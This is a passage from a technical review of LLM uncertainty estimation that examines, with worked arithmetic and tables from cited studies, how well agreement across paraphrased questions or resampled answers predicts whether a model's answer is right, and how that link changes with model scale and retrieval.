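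Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same image classifier twice with different sources of randomness and counted how often the two copies labelled an image differently. If each copy is wrong on a share e of the images, disagreement can range from 0, when they make identical errors, to 2e, when they never err on the same image. The measured disagreement was close to e. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, networks that differed only in their initial weights were wrong on an average of 33.7% of the images and disagreed on 30.7%.

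Jiang and colleagues proved that expected disagreement equals expected error if the predictions of all possible training runs, taken together, are calibrated in the sense above. Otherwise, the two differ by at most the calibration error. The proof applies whatever the source of randomness, and they note that it also covers two random predictions from a single network. It therefore still holds if an evaluator replaces training runs with different wordings of a question.

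However, their evidence that the condition is met in practice does not carry over to paraphrases. Separately trained networks make partly different mistakes, whereas a reworded question goes to the same model with the same weights, so an error learned in training can recur with every wording. Their own results show a milder version of this effect in networks that shared training data but not weights. Those networks disagreed less often than they erred, while networks trained on separate data disagreed slightly more often than they erred (0.354 against 0.341).

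Consistently wrong answers break the condition, which requires an answer given to 100% of wordings to be true every time. Each question with such an answer adds 1 to total agreement and nothing to total accuracy. If these questions make up a share w of a benchmark and the condition holds for all the others, average agreement exceeds accuracy by w. For example, if average agreement and accuracy are both 0.68 on 90% of questions, and the model is consistently wrong on the other 10%, overall agreement is 0.712 and accuracy is 0.612. Consistent abstentions have the same effect if the evaluator counts them as answers.

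The condition also has to hold for rare answers. In the ten-question example, suppose the model never gives the right answer to the last two questions. Its common answers are still right 80% of the time, but accuracy falls to 0.64. Kirsch and Gal (2022) give a more extreme case, with two possible answers, in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. The model again splits its predictions 80% to 20%, but the less common prediction is correct 70% of the time. Agreement is still 0.68, while accuracy is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38.

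Kirsch and Gal's main objection is that the method is circular. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, and an evaluator who has labels can measure accuracy directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when the test data resemble the training data. Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration worsened as disagreement rose, both on CIFAR-10 and on a related set of images, so the guarantee was weakest on the images where errors were most likely. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement. This link was stronger than the calibration theory could explain, so it is unclear when it will fail.

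There is little reason to assume that language models meet the condition. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested resampled answers and found that base models (those without further training to follow instructions) were well calibrated when they answered immediately, but not when they reasoned first. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction tuning made models more accurate but less well calibrated.

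### Agreement on whether the answer is right

*How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) defines P_C as the chance that a model's answers to two wordings of a problem are either both right or both wrong. The study measured it on 1,000 reasoning problems with 7,782 human-written paraphrases. In one task, the model reads that a woman is bowling and must decide whether a new sentence ("The bowling ball falls in the gutter first") makes it more or less likely that she is getting a strike.

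If a model is right on a share θ of the wordings of a problem, its answers to two random wordings are both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)². P_C is the average of θ² + (1 − θ)² over all problems, which simplifies to 1 minus twice the average of θ(1 − θ).

Accuracy sets a minimum for this score. Overall accuracy, a, is the average of θ. The average of θ² is at least a², so the average of θ(1 − θ) is at most a(1 − a). P_C is therefore at least 1 − 2a(1 − a), and a model with 80% accuracy cannot score below 1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.68. It scores exactly 0.68 if it is right on 80% of the wordings of every problem.

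Srikanth and colleagues also separate the effect of wording from the effect of some problems being harder than others. Grades of 1 for right and 0 for wrong have a total variance of a(1 − a). Part of it is variation among wordings of the same problem, which equals the average of θ(1 − θ), and the remainder is variation between problems. Three hypothetical models with 80% accuracy can have very different splits:

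| Pattern of right answers | P_C | Share of variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|
| All wordings of 80% of problems, no wordings of the others | 1.00 | 0% |
| All wordings of 60% of problems, half the wordings of the others | 0.80 | 62.5% |
| 80% of the wordings of every problem | 0.68 | 100% |

Part of any relation between accuracy and P_C is therefore arithmetical. The minimum P_C is 0.5 at 50% accuracy and rises to 0.905 at 95%. Suppose wording accounts for half of the variance in every model. P_C is then 1 − a(1 − a), or 0.75 at 50% accuracy, 0.84 at 80% and 0.95 at 95%. P_C rises with accuracy here even though wording has the same relative effect on every model. Dividing 1 − P_C by 2a(1 − a) gives the share of variance due to wording, which is a fairer way to compare models that differ in accuracy.

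The minimum agreement between grades rises again as accuracy falls below 50%, so a model that is nearly always wrong must also have high agreement. Faghih and colleagues compared the number of questions that each of 13 models answered correctly in at least one wording with the number it answered correctly in every wording. The gap tended to be widest at intermediate accuracy. A similar effect probably contributes to this pattern, since a model that is right on almost nothing or almost everything has few questions on which its grades can differ.

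The arithmetic is different for A, the agreement on the answers themselves. P_C equals A plus the chance that two wordings of a question get different wrong answers. That chance is zero with only two options, as in the reasoning problems, but it can be large for open questions. With four options, A can be as low as 0.25 for a model that scores at chance. Arithmetic therefore does not explain the weak but highly consistent models in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*.

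### How far agreement can separate right from wrong answers

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 1,000 questions, each worded several ways. The model answers 400 questions correctly in every wording and gives the same false answer to every wording of another 100. Its answers to the other 500 change with the wording, and it answers 40% of these correctly in the original wording.

Accuracy on the original wordings is (400 + 200)/1,000, or 60%. Among the 500 questions where the answers to all wordings agree, it is 400/500, or 80%. Treating disagreement as a warning would flag 300 of the 400 wrong answers, along with 200 of the 600 right ones. The AUROC of this test is 0.71.

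The improvement depends on how many answers are consistently wrong. In the table, overall accuracy stays at 60% and 400 questions stay consistently right, but some of the unstable questions move into the consistently wrong group. The values in the last column hold if the right answer's share on each unstable question equals the unstable group's accuracy, and if wrong answers to those questions never match.

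| Consistently wrong | Unstable (right on original wording) | Accuracy where all wordings agree | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 (200) | 80% | 0.58 |
| 200 | 400 (200) | 67% | 0.70 |
| 300 | 300 (200) | 57% | 0.83 |

In the last row, the model's answers are less accurate on questions with perfect agreement than on the rest, where 67% are right. An evaluator who trusted only consistent answers would therefore do worse than one who ignored agreement. Average agreement is also highest in this row, although overall accuracy has not changed.

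Average agreement in the first row is 0.58, close to the accuracy of 60%, but this is a coincidence, because two departures from the condition for equality almost cancel out. The condition requires all the unanimous answers to be true, but only 80% are. On the unstable questions, it requires 40% of the answers with a 40% share to be true, but all of them are. An evaluator who found such a match on one labelled benchmark could not assume it would hold on another.

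The evaluator also has to form these groups from the answers, because correctness labels don't show when a model changes from one wrong answer to another. In the SimpleQA tests by Faghih and colleagues, 70.3% of GPT-4.1's question sets had the same label for every wording, including the 25.0% of all sets that were correct throughout. Keeping only the same-label sets would therefore give an accuracy of 25.0/70.3, or about 36%, slightly below the model's accuracy on the original wordings. Even if the true share of mixed sets were 40%, the result would be only 42%.

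## How well agreement predicts that a single answer is right

Results on ParaRel suggest that a model's answers agree across wordings more often for known facts than for unknown ones. Elazar and colleagues counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly for at least one template, and as unknown otherwise. BERT-large gave matching answers to 65.2% of the pairs of wordings for known facts and 48.1% for unknown ones. For the other six models they tested, agreement was 12 to 17 points higher for known facts.

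BERT-large often repeated its errors, since agreement was 48.1% even on facts where every answer was wrong. The definition of a known fact also narrows the gap in agreement between the two groups, because one right answer is enough. A model that varies its guesses is more likely to be right at least once than one that repeats a single guess, so some lucky guesses count as known facts and lower that group's agreement. A stricter definition, such as being right on most templates, would probably have separated the groups further.

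Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, found no positive link between consistency and accuracy on TruthfulQA. They compared six automatic measures of agreement with two automatic measures of accuracy, using answers that OPT-2.7B, a small open model from Meta, generated with greedy decoding. The rank correlations ran from −0.25 to 0.11. Entailment, the agreement measure closest to human judgments of whether answers matched, had correlations of −0.25 and −0.22 with the accuracy measures, so more consistent answers tended to be slightly less accurate. The 0.11 correlation also links consistency with lower accuracy, because it comes from a measure that rises when answers contradict one another.

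Raj and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that consistency and accuracy are separate properties. TruthfulQA's questions are about common misconceptions, which a model may repeat under any wording. The two accuracy measures were also crude. One counts words shared with reference answers and the other uses a trained model to rate similarity, and their correlation was only 0.48. Random grading errors pull correlations towards zero, though they would not turn a positive correlation negative.

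### Predicting right answers on PopQA-TP

Rabinovich and colleagues tested the link on ordinary factual questions, with five open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted a logistic regression on 80% of the PopQA questions and used it to predict whether the model had answered the other 20% correctly. The regression had four predictors:

- agreement across wordings, scored by cosine similarity
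- resampling certainty, scored in the same way
- subject popularity, which is the logarithm of the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page
- question category, such as capital cities or film directors

The regression models the log-odds of a right answer to a question in category c as a_c + b_c × agreement + d_c × certainty + e_c × popularity. Each category has its own coefficients, so the weight on agreement can differ between categories.

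The models answered most questions incorrectly, so always predicting "wrong" would be correct 78% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. That leaves little room for a better predictor, so Rabinovich and colleagues repeated the test using only the categories in which a model answered more than 10% of questions correctly.

| Model | Always predicting "wrong" | All four predictors |
|---|---|---|
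| MT0-XXL | 0.684 | 0.809 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.696 | 0.829 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 0.629 | 0.794 |
| MPT-Instruct2 | 0.760 | 0.862 |
| GPT-NeoX | 0.644 | 0.791 |

The regression made 10 to 17 more correct predictions per 100 questions than the constant rule. To find out how much each predictor contributed, Rabinovich and colleagues removed each in turn from the regression for Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter Google model.

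| Predictors for Flan-UL2 | Share of predictions correct | Errors per 1,000 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None (always "wrong") | 0.696 | 304 |
| Rewording alone | 0.753 | 247 |
| Resampling alone | 0.769 | 231 |
| Rewording and resampling | 0.781 | 219 |
| Rewording, resampling and popularity | 0.782 | 218 |
| Rewording, resampling and category | 0.803 | 197 |
| All four | 0.829 | 171 |

Rewording alone eliminated 57 of the 304 errors (19%), resampling alone eliminated 24%, and the two together eliminated 28%. An evaluator who used both would still misjudge more than one answer in five. Adding rewording to resampling produced only 12 more correct predictions per 1,000, and some of that difference could be due to chance, since Rabinovich and colleagues give no margin of error for these percentages.

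These results also don't establish whether rewording or resampling is the better predictor. Resampling used 10 answers per question, while rewording used between 4 and 11, depending on the category. Which one ranks higher also depends on the measure. McFadden's pseudo-R² measures how much better the regression's probabilities fit the outcomes than a constant probability would, with 0 meaning no improvement. On the restricted set of categories, it was 0.164 for rewording and 0.156 for resampling. On all categories, it was 0.264 for rewording and 0.328 for resampling.

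Counting correct predictions can also understate a signal's value, because the count improves only when the signal moves a probability across 50%. Suppose half of a model's answers have high agreement and a 45% chance of being right, and the other half have low agreement and a 5% chance. The best prediction is still "wrong" for every answer, so using agreement doesn't raise the share of correct predictions. Yet agreement has an AUROC of about 0.77, and a person checking the answers would find most of the right ones in the high-agreement half.

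### Differences between categories

Agreement predicts accuracy partly because some categories are easier than others. The five models tended to be more accurate and more consistent on colours and sports, which have few plausible answers, than on authors and directors, which have many. Religion was an exception in all five models, with high consistency and relatively low accuracy. Since a short list of plausible answers raises agreement by itself, an evaluator who compares raw agreement scores across categories will overrate some answers.

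Agreement still predicted accuracy within categories. For Flan-UL2 on capital cities, an increase of one standard deviation in agreement across wordings multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.7, with resampling certainty and popularity held fixed. That would raise a 50% chance of being right to 73%. For sports, the multiplier was about 1.8. (Rabinovich and colleagues label these figures coefficients, but the p-values beside them make sense only if the figures are odds ratios, where 1 means no effect.) Since the effect remained after controlling for resampling certainty, rewording must have supplied some information that repeated sampling did not. However, these were two of the model's best categories, and the effect may be weaker in others.

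All five models date from 2022 or 2023, and the most accurate, MPT-Instruct2, answered only 22.4% of the questions correctly. An evaluator should not reuse the fitted coefficients for a current model, which will get different questions wrong.

### How agreement could recover a hidden probability

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, give a mathematical reason why agreement across wordings might measure confidence. They show that, under certain assumptions, an evaluator can recover the hidden probability that a closed model assigns to its answer by counting how often the answer stays the same when the question is reworded.

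Their proof covers a question with two possible answers, A and B. Let z be the model's log-odds for A at the average of its internal representations across wordings. The hidden probability of A is then 1/(1 + e^(−z)), or 0.75 if z is 1.1. Each rewording adds a random amount ε to z, and the model answers A whenever z + ε is above zero, so the share of wordings that produce A is the probability that ε is greater than −z.

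Suppose that ε follows the standard logistic distribution, a symmetrical bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve. The probability that ε exceeds −z is then 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the same expression as the hidden probability. In the example, the model would answer A to 75% of wordings, although greedy decoding does not reveal any uncertainty on any single wording.

Agreement depends on how much the rewordings disturb the model. If the noise has scale s instead of 1, agreement becomes 1/(1 + e^(−z/s)). With z at 1.1, light edits with a scale of 0.5 would produce 90% agreement, and heavy edits with a scale of 2 would produce 63%. The evaluator cannot observe the scale from outside the model. Yang and colleagues adjusted the randomness of the rewriting to balance accuracy against calibration, but this adjustment requires labelled questions.

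They tested the assumption about the noise by measuring the noise inside the models over 100 rewordings, and report that it was often close to logistic. They expect the result to be informative also for questions with more than two options if two answers are much more likely than the rest, but they did not prove this.

Even if every assumption holds, the recovered figure is the model's own probability, which may be far from the chance that the answer is true. Under the theorem, if the noise has the same scale for every question, a higher hidden probability always produces higher agreement, so the two signals rank the answers in the same order and have the same AUROC. Any difference between them must come from something the theorem doesn't cover.

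### Rewording compared with token probabilities

Yang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B on multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA benchmarks. In general, each model rewrote the questions itself, without seeing the answer options, and then answered ten rewritten versions of each with greedy decoding. The most common answer became the prediction, and its share of the ten answers became the confidence score.

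Four kinds of rewording were tested: replacing words with synonyms, changing the sentence structure, reconstructing the whole question, and expanding it with extra detail. Expansion and synonyms gave the best results on average, although expansion risks changing the question's meaning. For example, one question asks which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food. The answer is saliva in the mouth, but Mistral-7B's expanded version mentions "enzyme secretion", which echoes two of the wrong options, enzymes in the stomach and enzymes in the small intestine.

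Yang and colleagues report that rewording usually raised AUROC by 10 to 40 points over a baseline that gives every answer 100% confidence. Because all of that baseline's scores are tied, its AUROC is 0.5 by construction, and beating it shows only that agreement carries some information about whether an answer is right. The probabilities the model assigned to the answer options are a more demanding comparison, as are repeated samples of the original question. Yang and colleagues drew those samples with top-k decoding, in which the model picks at random from the 40 most likely next words.

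| Model on ARC-Challenge | Signal | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Token probabilities | 0.742 | 0.741 | 0.503 |
| Mistral-7B | Rewording | 0.602 | 0.847 | 0.509 |
| Mistral-7B | Resampling | 0.746 | 0.600 | 0.511 |
| Llama-2-7B | Token probabilities | 0.483 | 0.621 | 0.853 |
| Llama-2-7B | Rewording | 0.373 | 0.687 | 0.778 |
| Llama-2-7B | Resampling | 0.436 | 0.602 | 0.761 |
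| Llama-2-13B | Token probabilities | 0.508 | 0.669 | 0.704 |
| Llama-2-13B | Rewording | 0.445 | 0.721 | 0.714 |
| Llama-2-13B | Resampling | 0.462 | 0.753 | 0.679 |

For each model, the rewording rows show only the kind of rewording, out of four, that had the best Brier score, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. Rewording had a higher AUROC than token probabilities for all three models on all three benchmarks. For Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, rewording scored 0.847 and token probabilities scored 0.741.

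The procedure also lowered accuracy, from 74.2% to 60.2% in that case. This makes the AUROCs hard to compare, because each one measures how well a signal separates right from wrong among a different set of answers. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and its confidence scores are no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. Rewording then turns 20 of the right answers wrong, and all 20 have lower agreement than any answer that stayed right. If agreement is no better than chance at separating the 30 original errors from the right answers, the AUROC rises to (20 × 1 + 30 × 0.5)/50 = 0.7, because rewording added 20 errors that were easy to detect.

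The Brier score takes account of both accuracy and confidence. For each question, the evaluator squares the difference between 1 and the confidence in the right option, then adds the square of the confidence in each other option. A right answer held at 100% confidence scores 0 and a wrong answer held at 100% scores 2, so lower is better. Token probabilities scored better than rewording in seven of the nine comparisons, but rewording has a large practical advantage because it works on models whose probabilities are unavailable.

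Some of the lost accuracy is avoidable. Yang and colleagues replaced the model's original answer with the most common answer across the rewordings, so poor rewordings could change the prediction. An evaluator can instead keep the original answer and use the rewordings only to decide how much to trust it, as Rabinovich and colleagues did. This leaves accuracy unchanged, and the AUROC applies to the answers that users would receive.

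As the number of rewordings increased, AUROC and calibration error improved but accuracy dropped slightly, and the Brier score was best at about five rewordings. Yang and colleagues suggest that some rewordings destroyed the meaning of the question.

Token probabilities also depend on the exact prompt. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) tests whether trivial changes to a prompt change the decisions of methods that judge whether a model knows an answer. For Llama-3.1-70B on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, one method based on token probabilities made the same accept-or-reject decision on 96% of questions when a typing error was the only change. But the method rejected few questions in either version, and of those it rejected at least once, it rejected only 57% both times. For a method that asks the model how confident it is, the overlap was 40%. An evaluator who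 flags doubtful answers from a single prompt would therefore get a noticeably different list after a typing error.

### Rewording, resampling and stated confidence in newer models

More recently, Wu and colleagues tested 16 models from the GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They compared agreement across paraphrases, agreement among repeated samples, the model's stated confidence, and their own neutral-sentence method, cross-contextual consistency (C3). The table gives the average AUROC on three of their six benchmarks.

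| Benchmark | Rewording | Resampling | Stated confidence | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.634 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.722 |
| MMLU High School Statistics | 0.547 | 0.577 | 0.496 | 0.597 |
| FActScore (short biographies) | 0.828 | 0.858 | 0.496 | 0.873 |

Agreement across rewordings predicted accuracy slightly less well than agreement across resampled answers on all three datasets. It was the better predictor for 5 of the 16 models on CommonsenseQA and for 2 of the 16 on each of the other two. All the experiments used a temperature of 1, so the rewording score reflects random sampling as well as wording.

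The other three benchmarks cannot be used to compare rewording with resampling. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, rewording has an AUROC exactly 0.020 lower than resampling and a calibration error exactly 0.015 higher for all 16 models. On SimpleQA and HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the size of the difference varies between models, but each model has the same difference, to within 0.001, on all four reported measures. Separate measurements would not be expected to differ so uniformly. This also casts doubt on the SimpleQA figures for paraphrase agreement quoted earlier.

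The labels in this study also differ from those in the PopQA-TP tests. Wu and colleagues sampled each question repeatedly and counted it as right if the model's average score was at least 0.5. Their AUROC therefore measures how well a signal identifies questions that the model usually gets right. The model can still answer such a question wrongly, which matters to a user who receives only one answer.

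Besides AUROC and calibration error, the reported measures include two areas under precision–recall curves, one for finding right answers and one for finding wrong answers. Precision is the share of selected answers that belong to the target group, and recall is the share of the target group that is selected. These scores are easy to misread because a signal no better than chance scores about the same as the target group's share of all answers. On SimpleQA, stated confidence ranked answers no better than chance (AUROC 0.490) but scored 0.846 for finding wrong answers because most of the answers were wrong.

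C3 had the highest AUROC on all six benchmarks. It measures the distance between a set of 30 answers to the original question and a set of 30 answers given after neutral sentences. In principle, a model that guesses evenly among the options would get a perfect score, because its answers have the same distribution in both cases. The method may still work because guesses on open questions would rarely coincide with only 30 answers in each set. The choice of neutral sentence seems to matter little. On SimpleQA, C3 had an AUROC of 0.823 with sentences written by GPT-4.1 and 0.801 with random text from the web.

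The weak results on statistics questions suggest that the answer format matters too. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't work through the problem and their guesses could easily match. Biographies contain many details that a model can get wrong in different ways, so agreement is more informative there.

*The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) also goes beyond short answers. It states the assumption behind consistency-based confidence scores as three mathematical hypotheses and reports support for them on eight datasets, which cover question answering, summarization, and translating questions into SQL database queries. Its new score, based on the similarity between outputs, outperformed some existing methods.

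None of the studies in this section tested a model released in 2026. The newest models Wu and colleagues tested were from the 2025 GPT-5 series, and they tested those only on the statistics questions.

### When rewording is worth the extra queries

Rewording the question appears to improve prediction most when a model gives nearly the same answer in every sample. Yang and colleagues tested this by combining rewording with top-k sampling. For Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, resampling alone had an AUROC of 0.600, and adding any of four kinds of rewording raised it to between 0.820 and 0.864. All four kinds also improved prediction for Llama-2-7B on all three benchmarks, but they made it worse for Llama-2-13B on every benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, the larger Llama model's AUROC fell from 0.753 to between 0.669 and 0.743.

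A likely explanation is that Mistral-7B was much more overconfident than Llama-2-13B. On ARC-Challenge, its resampling confidence had a calibration error of 0.272, slightly above its error rate of 0.254, as happens when nearly all the samples match on nearly every question. Rewording the questions reduced this misleading agreement. Llama-2-13B had a calibration error of only 0.125, although it was wrong more than half the time, so its samples already varied on difficult questions. Rewording then mainly added noise and lowered accuracy.

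An evaluator can check whether disagreement comes from the wording or from random sampling by drawing two answers for each of five wordings. The ten answers make 45 pairs, of which 5 share a wording and 40 do not. If, averaged over many questions, pairs with the same wording match 95% of the time and the others match 60% of the time, the wording causes most of the disagreement. Resampling a single wording would miss it. If both figures are about 60%, rewording reveals nothing that resampling would not.

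Rewording also requires more work per answer than resampling. Ten samples require ten answers to one prompt, while ten automatic rewordings require ten rewrites, ten answers and some check that the meaning hasn't changed. Templates avoid the rewriting but still require the extra answers. With six rewordings and the original, an evaluator using the PopQA-TP method would run 7,000 greedy queries for every 1,000 questions. Based on the Flan-UL2 results, adding these queries to resampling would correct 12 judgments, or nearly 600 queries per correction. At a hypothetical tenth of a cent per query, each correction would cost about 58 cents, which is easier to justify for checking medical facts than for a trivia game.

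An evaluator can reduce computation by sampling answers first and rewording only the questions on which the samples agree. Disagreement among samples already suggests that an answer may be wrong, so rewording those questions is less likely to change the evaluator's judgment. If the samples are unanimous on 60% of questions, the evaluator avoids rewording the other 40%. Token probabilities, where available, take even less computation because they come with the original answer. Their AUROC ranged from 0.621 to 0.818 in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

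The evaluator should compare these options on labelled questions before adopting the most expensive one, but a small test will detect only large differences. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.07. A test of this size can detect a gain like the one for Mistral-7B, but probably not a gap of 0.03 like the one between rewording and resampling on FActScore.

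## How the link changes across models and with scale

More accurate models usually give more consistent answers, but some of the least accurate models are the most consistent. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found both patterns in tests of 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The nearly 53,000 questions cover school science, reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and academic subjects. GPT-4o mini wrote five rewordings of each question, and the four answer options stayed in the same order. A model counted as consistent on a question if it chose the same option for the original and all five rewordings. On average, models were consistent on roughly 70% to 85% of questions.

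A plot of accuracy against consistency, with one point for each model on each benchmark, forms a U. Consistency is high at both ends of the accuracy scale and lower in between. The Pearson correlation between the two, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, is 0.79 for models with 16 to 150 billion parameters and −0.51 for models with up to 15 billion.

### Weak models that seem to ignore the question

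The left arm of the U probably comes from models that pick the same option whatever the question. Four of the weakest models (Falcon 7B, two versions of Bloom and EuroLLM 1.7B) have the same accuracy as one another on each of the six benchmarks, to the nearest percentage point, scoring 22% on ARC-C, 25% on HellaSwag, 23% on MMLU, 27% on OpenBookQA, 22% on RACE and 25% on SciQ. Two others, Gemma 7B and the base version of Mistral Nemo, each differ from them by one point on one benchmark.

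Random guessing would not produce these scores. A model that guessed on all 11,949 RACE questions would almost always score between 24% and 26%, but five of these six models scored 22% and the other scored 23%. Scores this similar could arise if the models favored the same answer position. Models that always chose the first option, for example, would all get the same score, and that score would be below 25% if the correct answer was listed first in fewer than a quarter of the questions.

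The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the models are too simple to respond to small changes in wording. They acknowledge that this does not explain why the most consistent models are also wrong most often. Both findings would make sense if these models made a fixed choice regardless of the question, because their answers would never change and would be right only by chance.

A few such models can reverse a correlation. Suppose five models have accuracies of 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and consistency of 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%. The correlation is 1. Adding two models with 24% accuracy and 100% consistency changes it to −0.50. The six weakest models make up about a quarter of the points in the smaller group, so the reported −0.51 does not show that consistency falls as accuracy rises among small models that respond to the question.

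Size also separates the two arms imperfectly. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B both averaged 79% accuracy, higher than three of the larger models. An evaluator can check directly for a fixed choice by shuffling the options for each wording. If a model always picks the first of four options, the content of its answers will then match on only about 25% of pairs.

### What the correlation among larger models measures

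The correlation of 0.79 partly reflects differences between benchmarks. The eight models with published sizes above 15 billion parameters had average accuracies from 72% to 87%. They averaged 92% on SciQ but 70% on RACE, so accuracy varied more between benchmarks than between models. Models were also least consistent on RACE. Pooling results across benchmarks would therefore produce a positive correlation even if all eight models were equally consistent on any given benchmark.

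Testing whether a model's consistency predicts its accuracy would require comparing models on the same questions, or first averaging each model's results over all six benchmarks. Part of the correlation also follows from arithmetic, because a model that is nearly always right must give mostly the same answer to different phrasings of a question.

The accuracy rankings barely depended on the wording. For each benchmark, the researchers ranked the models by accuracy on the original questions and again by typical accuracy on randomly chosen wordings. The rank correlation between the two lists was above 0.9 on every benchmark, even though most models scored lower on the rewordings. So if agreement fails to rank models correctly, the choice of original wording is probably not the reason.

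### Scale and retrieval in older models

In earlier tests on ParaRel*, consistency and accuracy rose together as models grew. Hagström and colleagues compared four sizes of LLaMA with Atlas, a much smaller model that retrieves 20 Wikipedia passages before it answers.

| Model | Consistency | Accuracy | Right on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (340 million parameters) | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
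| LLaMA 7B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| LLaMA 33B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Atlas-base (330 million), no retrieval | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Atlas-base (330 million) | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Atlas-large (880 million) | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.47 |

LLaMA gained about one point of consistency each time its size doubled. Atlas-base was more consistent than LLaMA 65B, which has about 200 times as many parameters, although the two models answered every wording correctly for nearly the same share of facts. Retrieval probably explains most of Atlas's advantage, since its scores on both measures fell sharply when retrieval was removed. However, Atlas was not trained to work without retrieval, so the drop may exaggerate the benefit.

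None of these models is both highly consistent and very inaccurate, so the results show only the side of a U-shaped curve where consistency rises with accuracy. The ParaRel baseline that always gives a relation's most common answer would fall on the other side, because it is highly consistent but very inaccurate.

### Agreement when every wording retrieves the same passages

When a model uses retrieval, its answers to different wordings of a question may agree because they rely on the same text. On average, about half of the passages Atlas retrieved for one wording also appeared among those it retrieved for another. Hagström and colleagues tested the effect of this overlap by giving Atlas-base identical passages for every wording.

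When the passages were relevant to the question, consistency rose from 0.74 to 0.79 and accuracy stayed at 0.80. At least some of the added agreement was on right answers, since the share of facts that Atlas got right on every wording rose from 0.42 to 0.48. The researchers measured accuracy on only one wording, so improvements on the others would not appear in that figure.

Identical passages did not raise consistency when they were irrelevant. With passages about a different subject, consistency was 0.61 and accuracy was 0.42, almost the same as with no retrieval. With random passages, consistency was 0.58 and accuracy was again 0.42. The model evidently uses retrieved text mainly when it is relevant to the question.

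A retrieval system can give a wrong answer because it found the wrong passage or because it misread the right one. If every wording of a question retrieves the same passages, disagreement between the answers can reveal only the second kind of error. Suppose five wordings of a question about a footballer's birthplace all retrieve an article about another player with the same name. The model may read the article correctly each time and give the same wrong town. An evaluator can record the passages and check whether answers still agree when the wordings retrieve different ones. Agreement between answers based on separate articles is stronger evidence of accuracy than agreement between five readings of one article.

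### Scale and reasoning in Qwen 3

Faghih and colleagues isolated the effect of scale better by comparing six sizes of one model series, Qwen 3. They ran each model with and without long reasoning, in which the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Without reasoning, the mismatch rate averaged over the four benchmarks fell from 18.0% for the smallest model to 9.2% at 14 billion parameters, and was 9.7% at 32 billion. The table shows results for the two factual benchmarks, with the result without reasoning first in each cell.

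| Parameters | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA mismatch rate | SimpleQA mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 20.4% / 21.3% | 21.9% / 20.0% | 9.1% / 28.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 16.9% / 53.1% | 23.1% / 17.7% | 21.8% / 13.7% |
| 4 billion | 35.7% / 67.5% | 19.0% / 10.9% | 20.3% / 18.8% |
| 8 billion | 47.4% / 72.9% | 15.7% / 8.0% | 16.3% / 20.2% |
| 14 billion | 62.6% / 76.1% | 11.7% / 9.9% | 16.3% / 19.2% |
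| 32 billion | 65.2% / 81.8% | 13.7% / 9.5% | 15.0% / 20.5% |

On TruthfulQA, larger models were generally more accurate and more stable, and reasoning improved both measures at every size. Some differences are small, and the fall from 11.7% to 9.9% at 14 billion parameters could easily be due to chance. The comparison also uses different sets of questions, because the graders reached an accepted verdict on 343 to 388 questions per model without reasoning but only 226 to 293 with it. If the missing questions were harder to answer or grade, the benefit of reasoning may be smaller than it looks.

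SimpleQA shows no such trend. Reasoning raised the mismatch rate at four of the six sizes, and the lowest rate came from the smallest model run without reasoning. In that setting, the model declined to answer 90.3% of the questions and got none right, so its grades could not change much. With reasoning, it declined 38.2% and gave wrong answers to most of the rest.

No Qwen 3 model answered more than 5% of the original SimpleQA questions correctly, so nearly all the changes in grade were between wrong answers and abstentions. These changes provide little evidence about whether agreement tracks accuracy.

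*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports that models became less consistent when asked to reason step by step. When the most common of five step-by-step answers to each question was used, accuracy typically rose by less than 3% and consistency fell by about 7%. Many of the models could not follow the procedure reliably. Reasoning helped Qwen 3 on TruthfulQA, possibly because it has a built-in reasoning mode, though the benchmarks and scoring rules also differ.

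### Comparing models within and across families

Models in the same series share much of their training data and methods, while models from different developers can differ in many ways that affect consistency. In *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, Campese and Lauriola tested 11 models from five families, with 3.8 to 235 billion parameters. They took 500 questions from each of two datasets, SimpleQA and PopQA-TP, and had other models reword them in English, Italian, German, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese.

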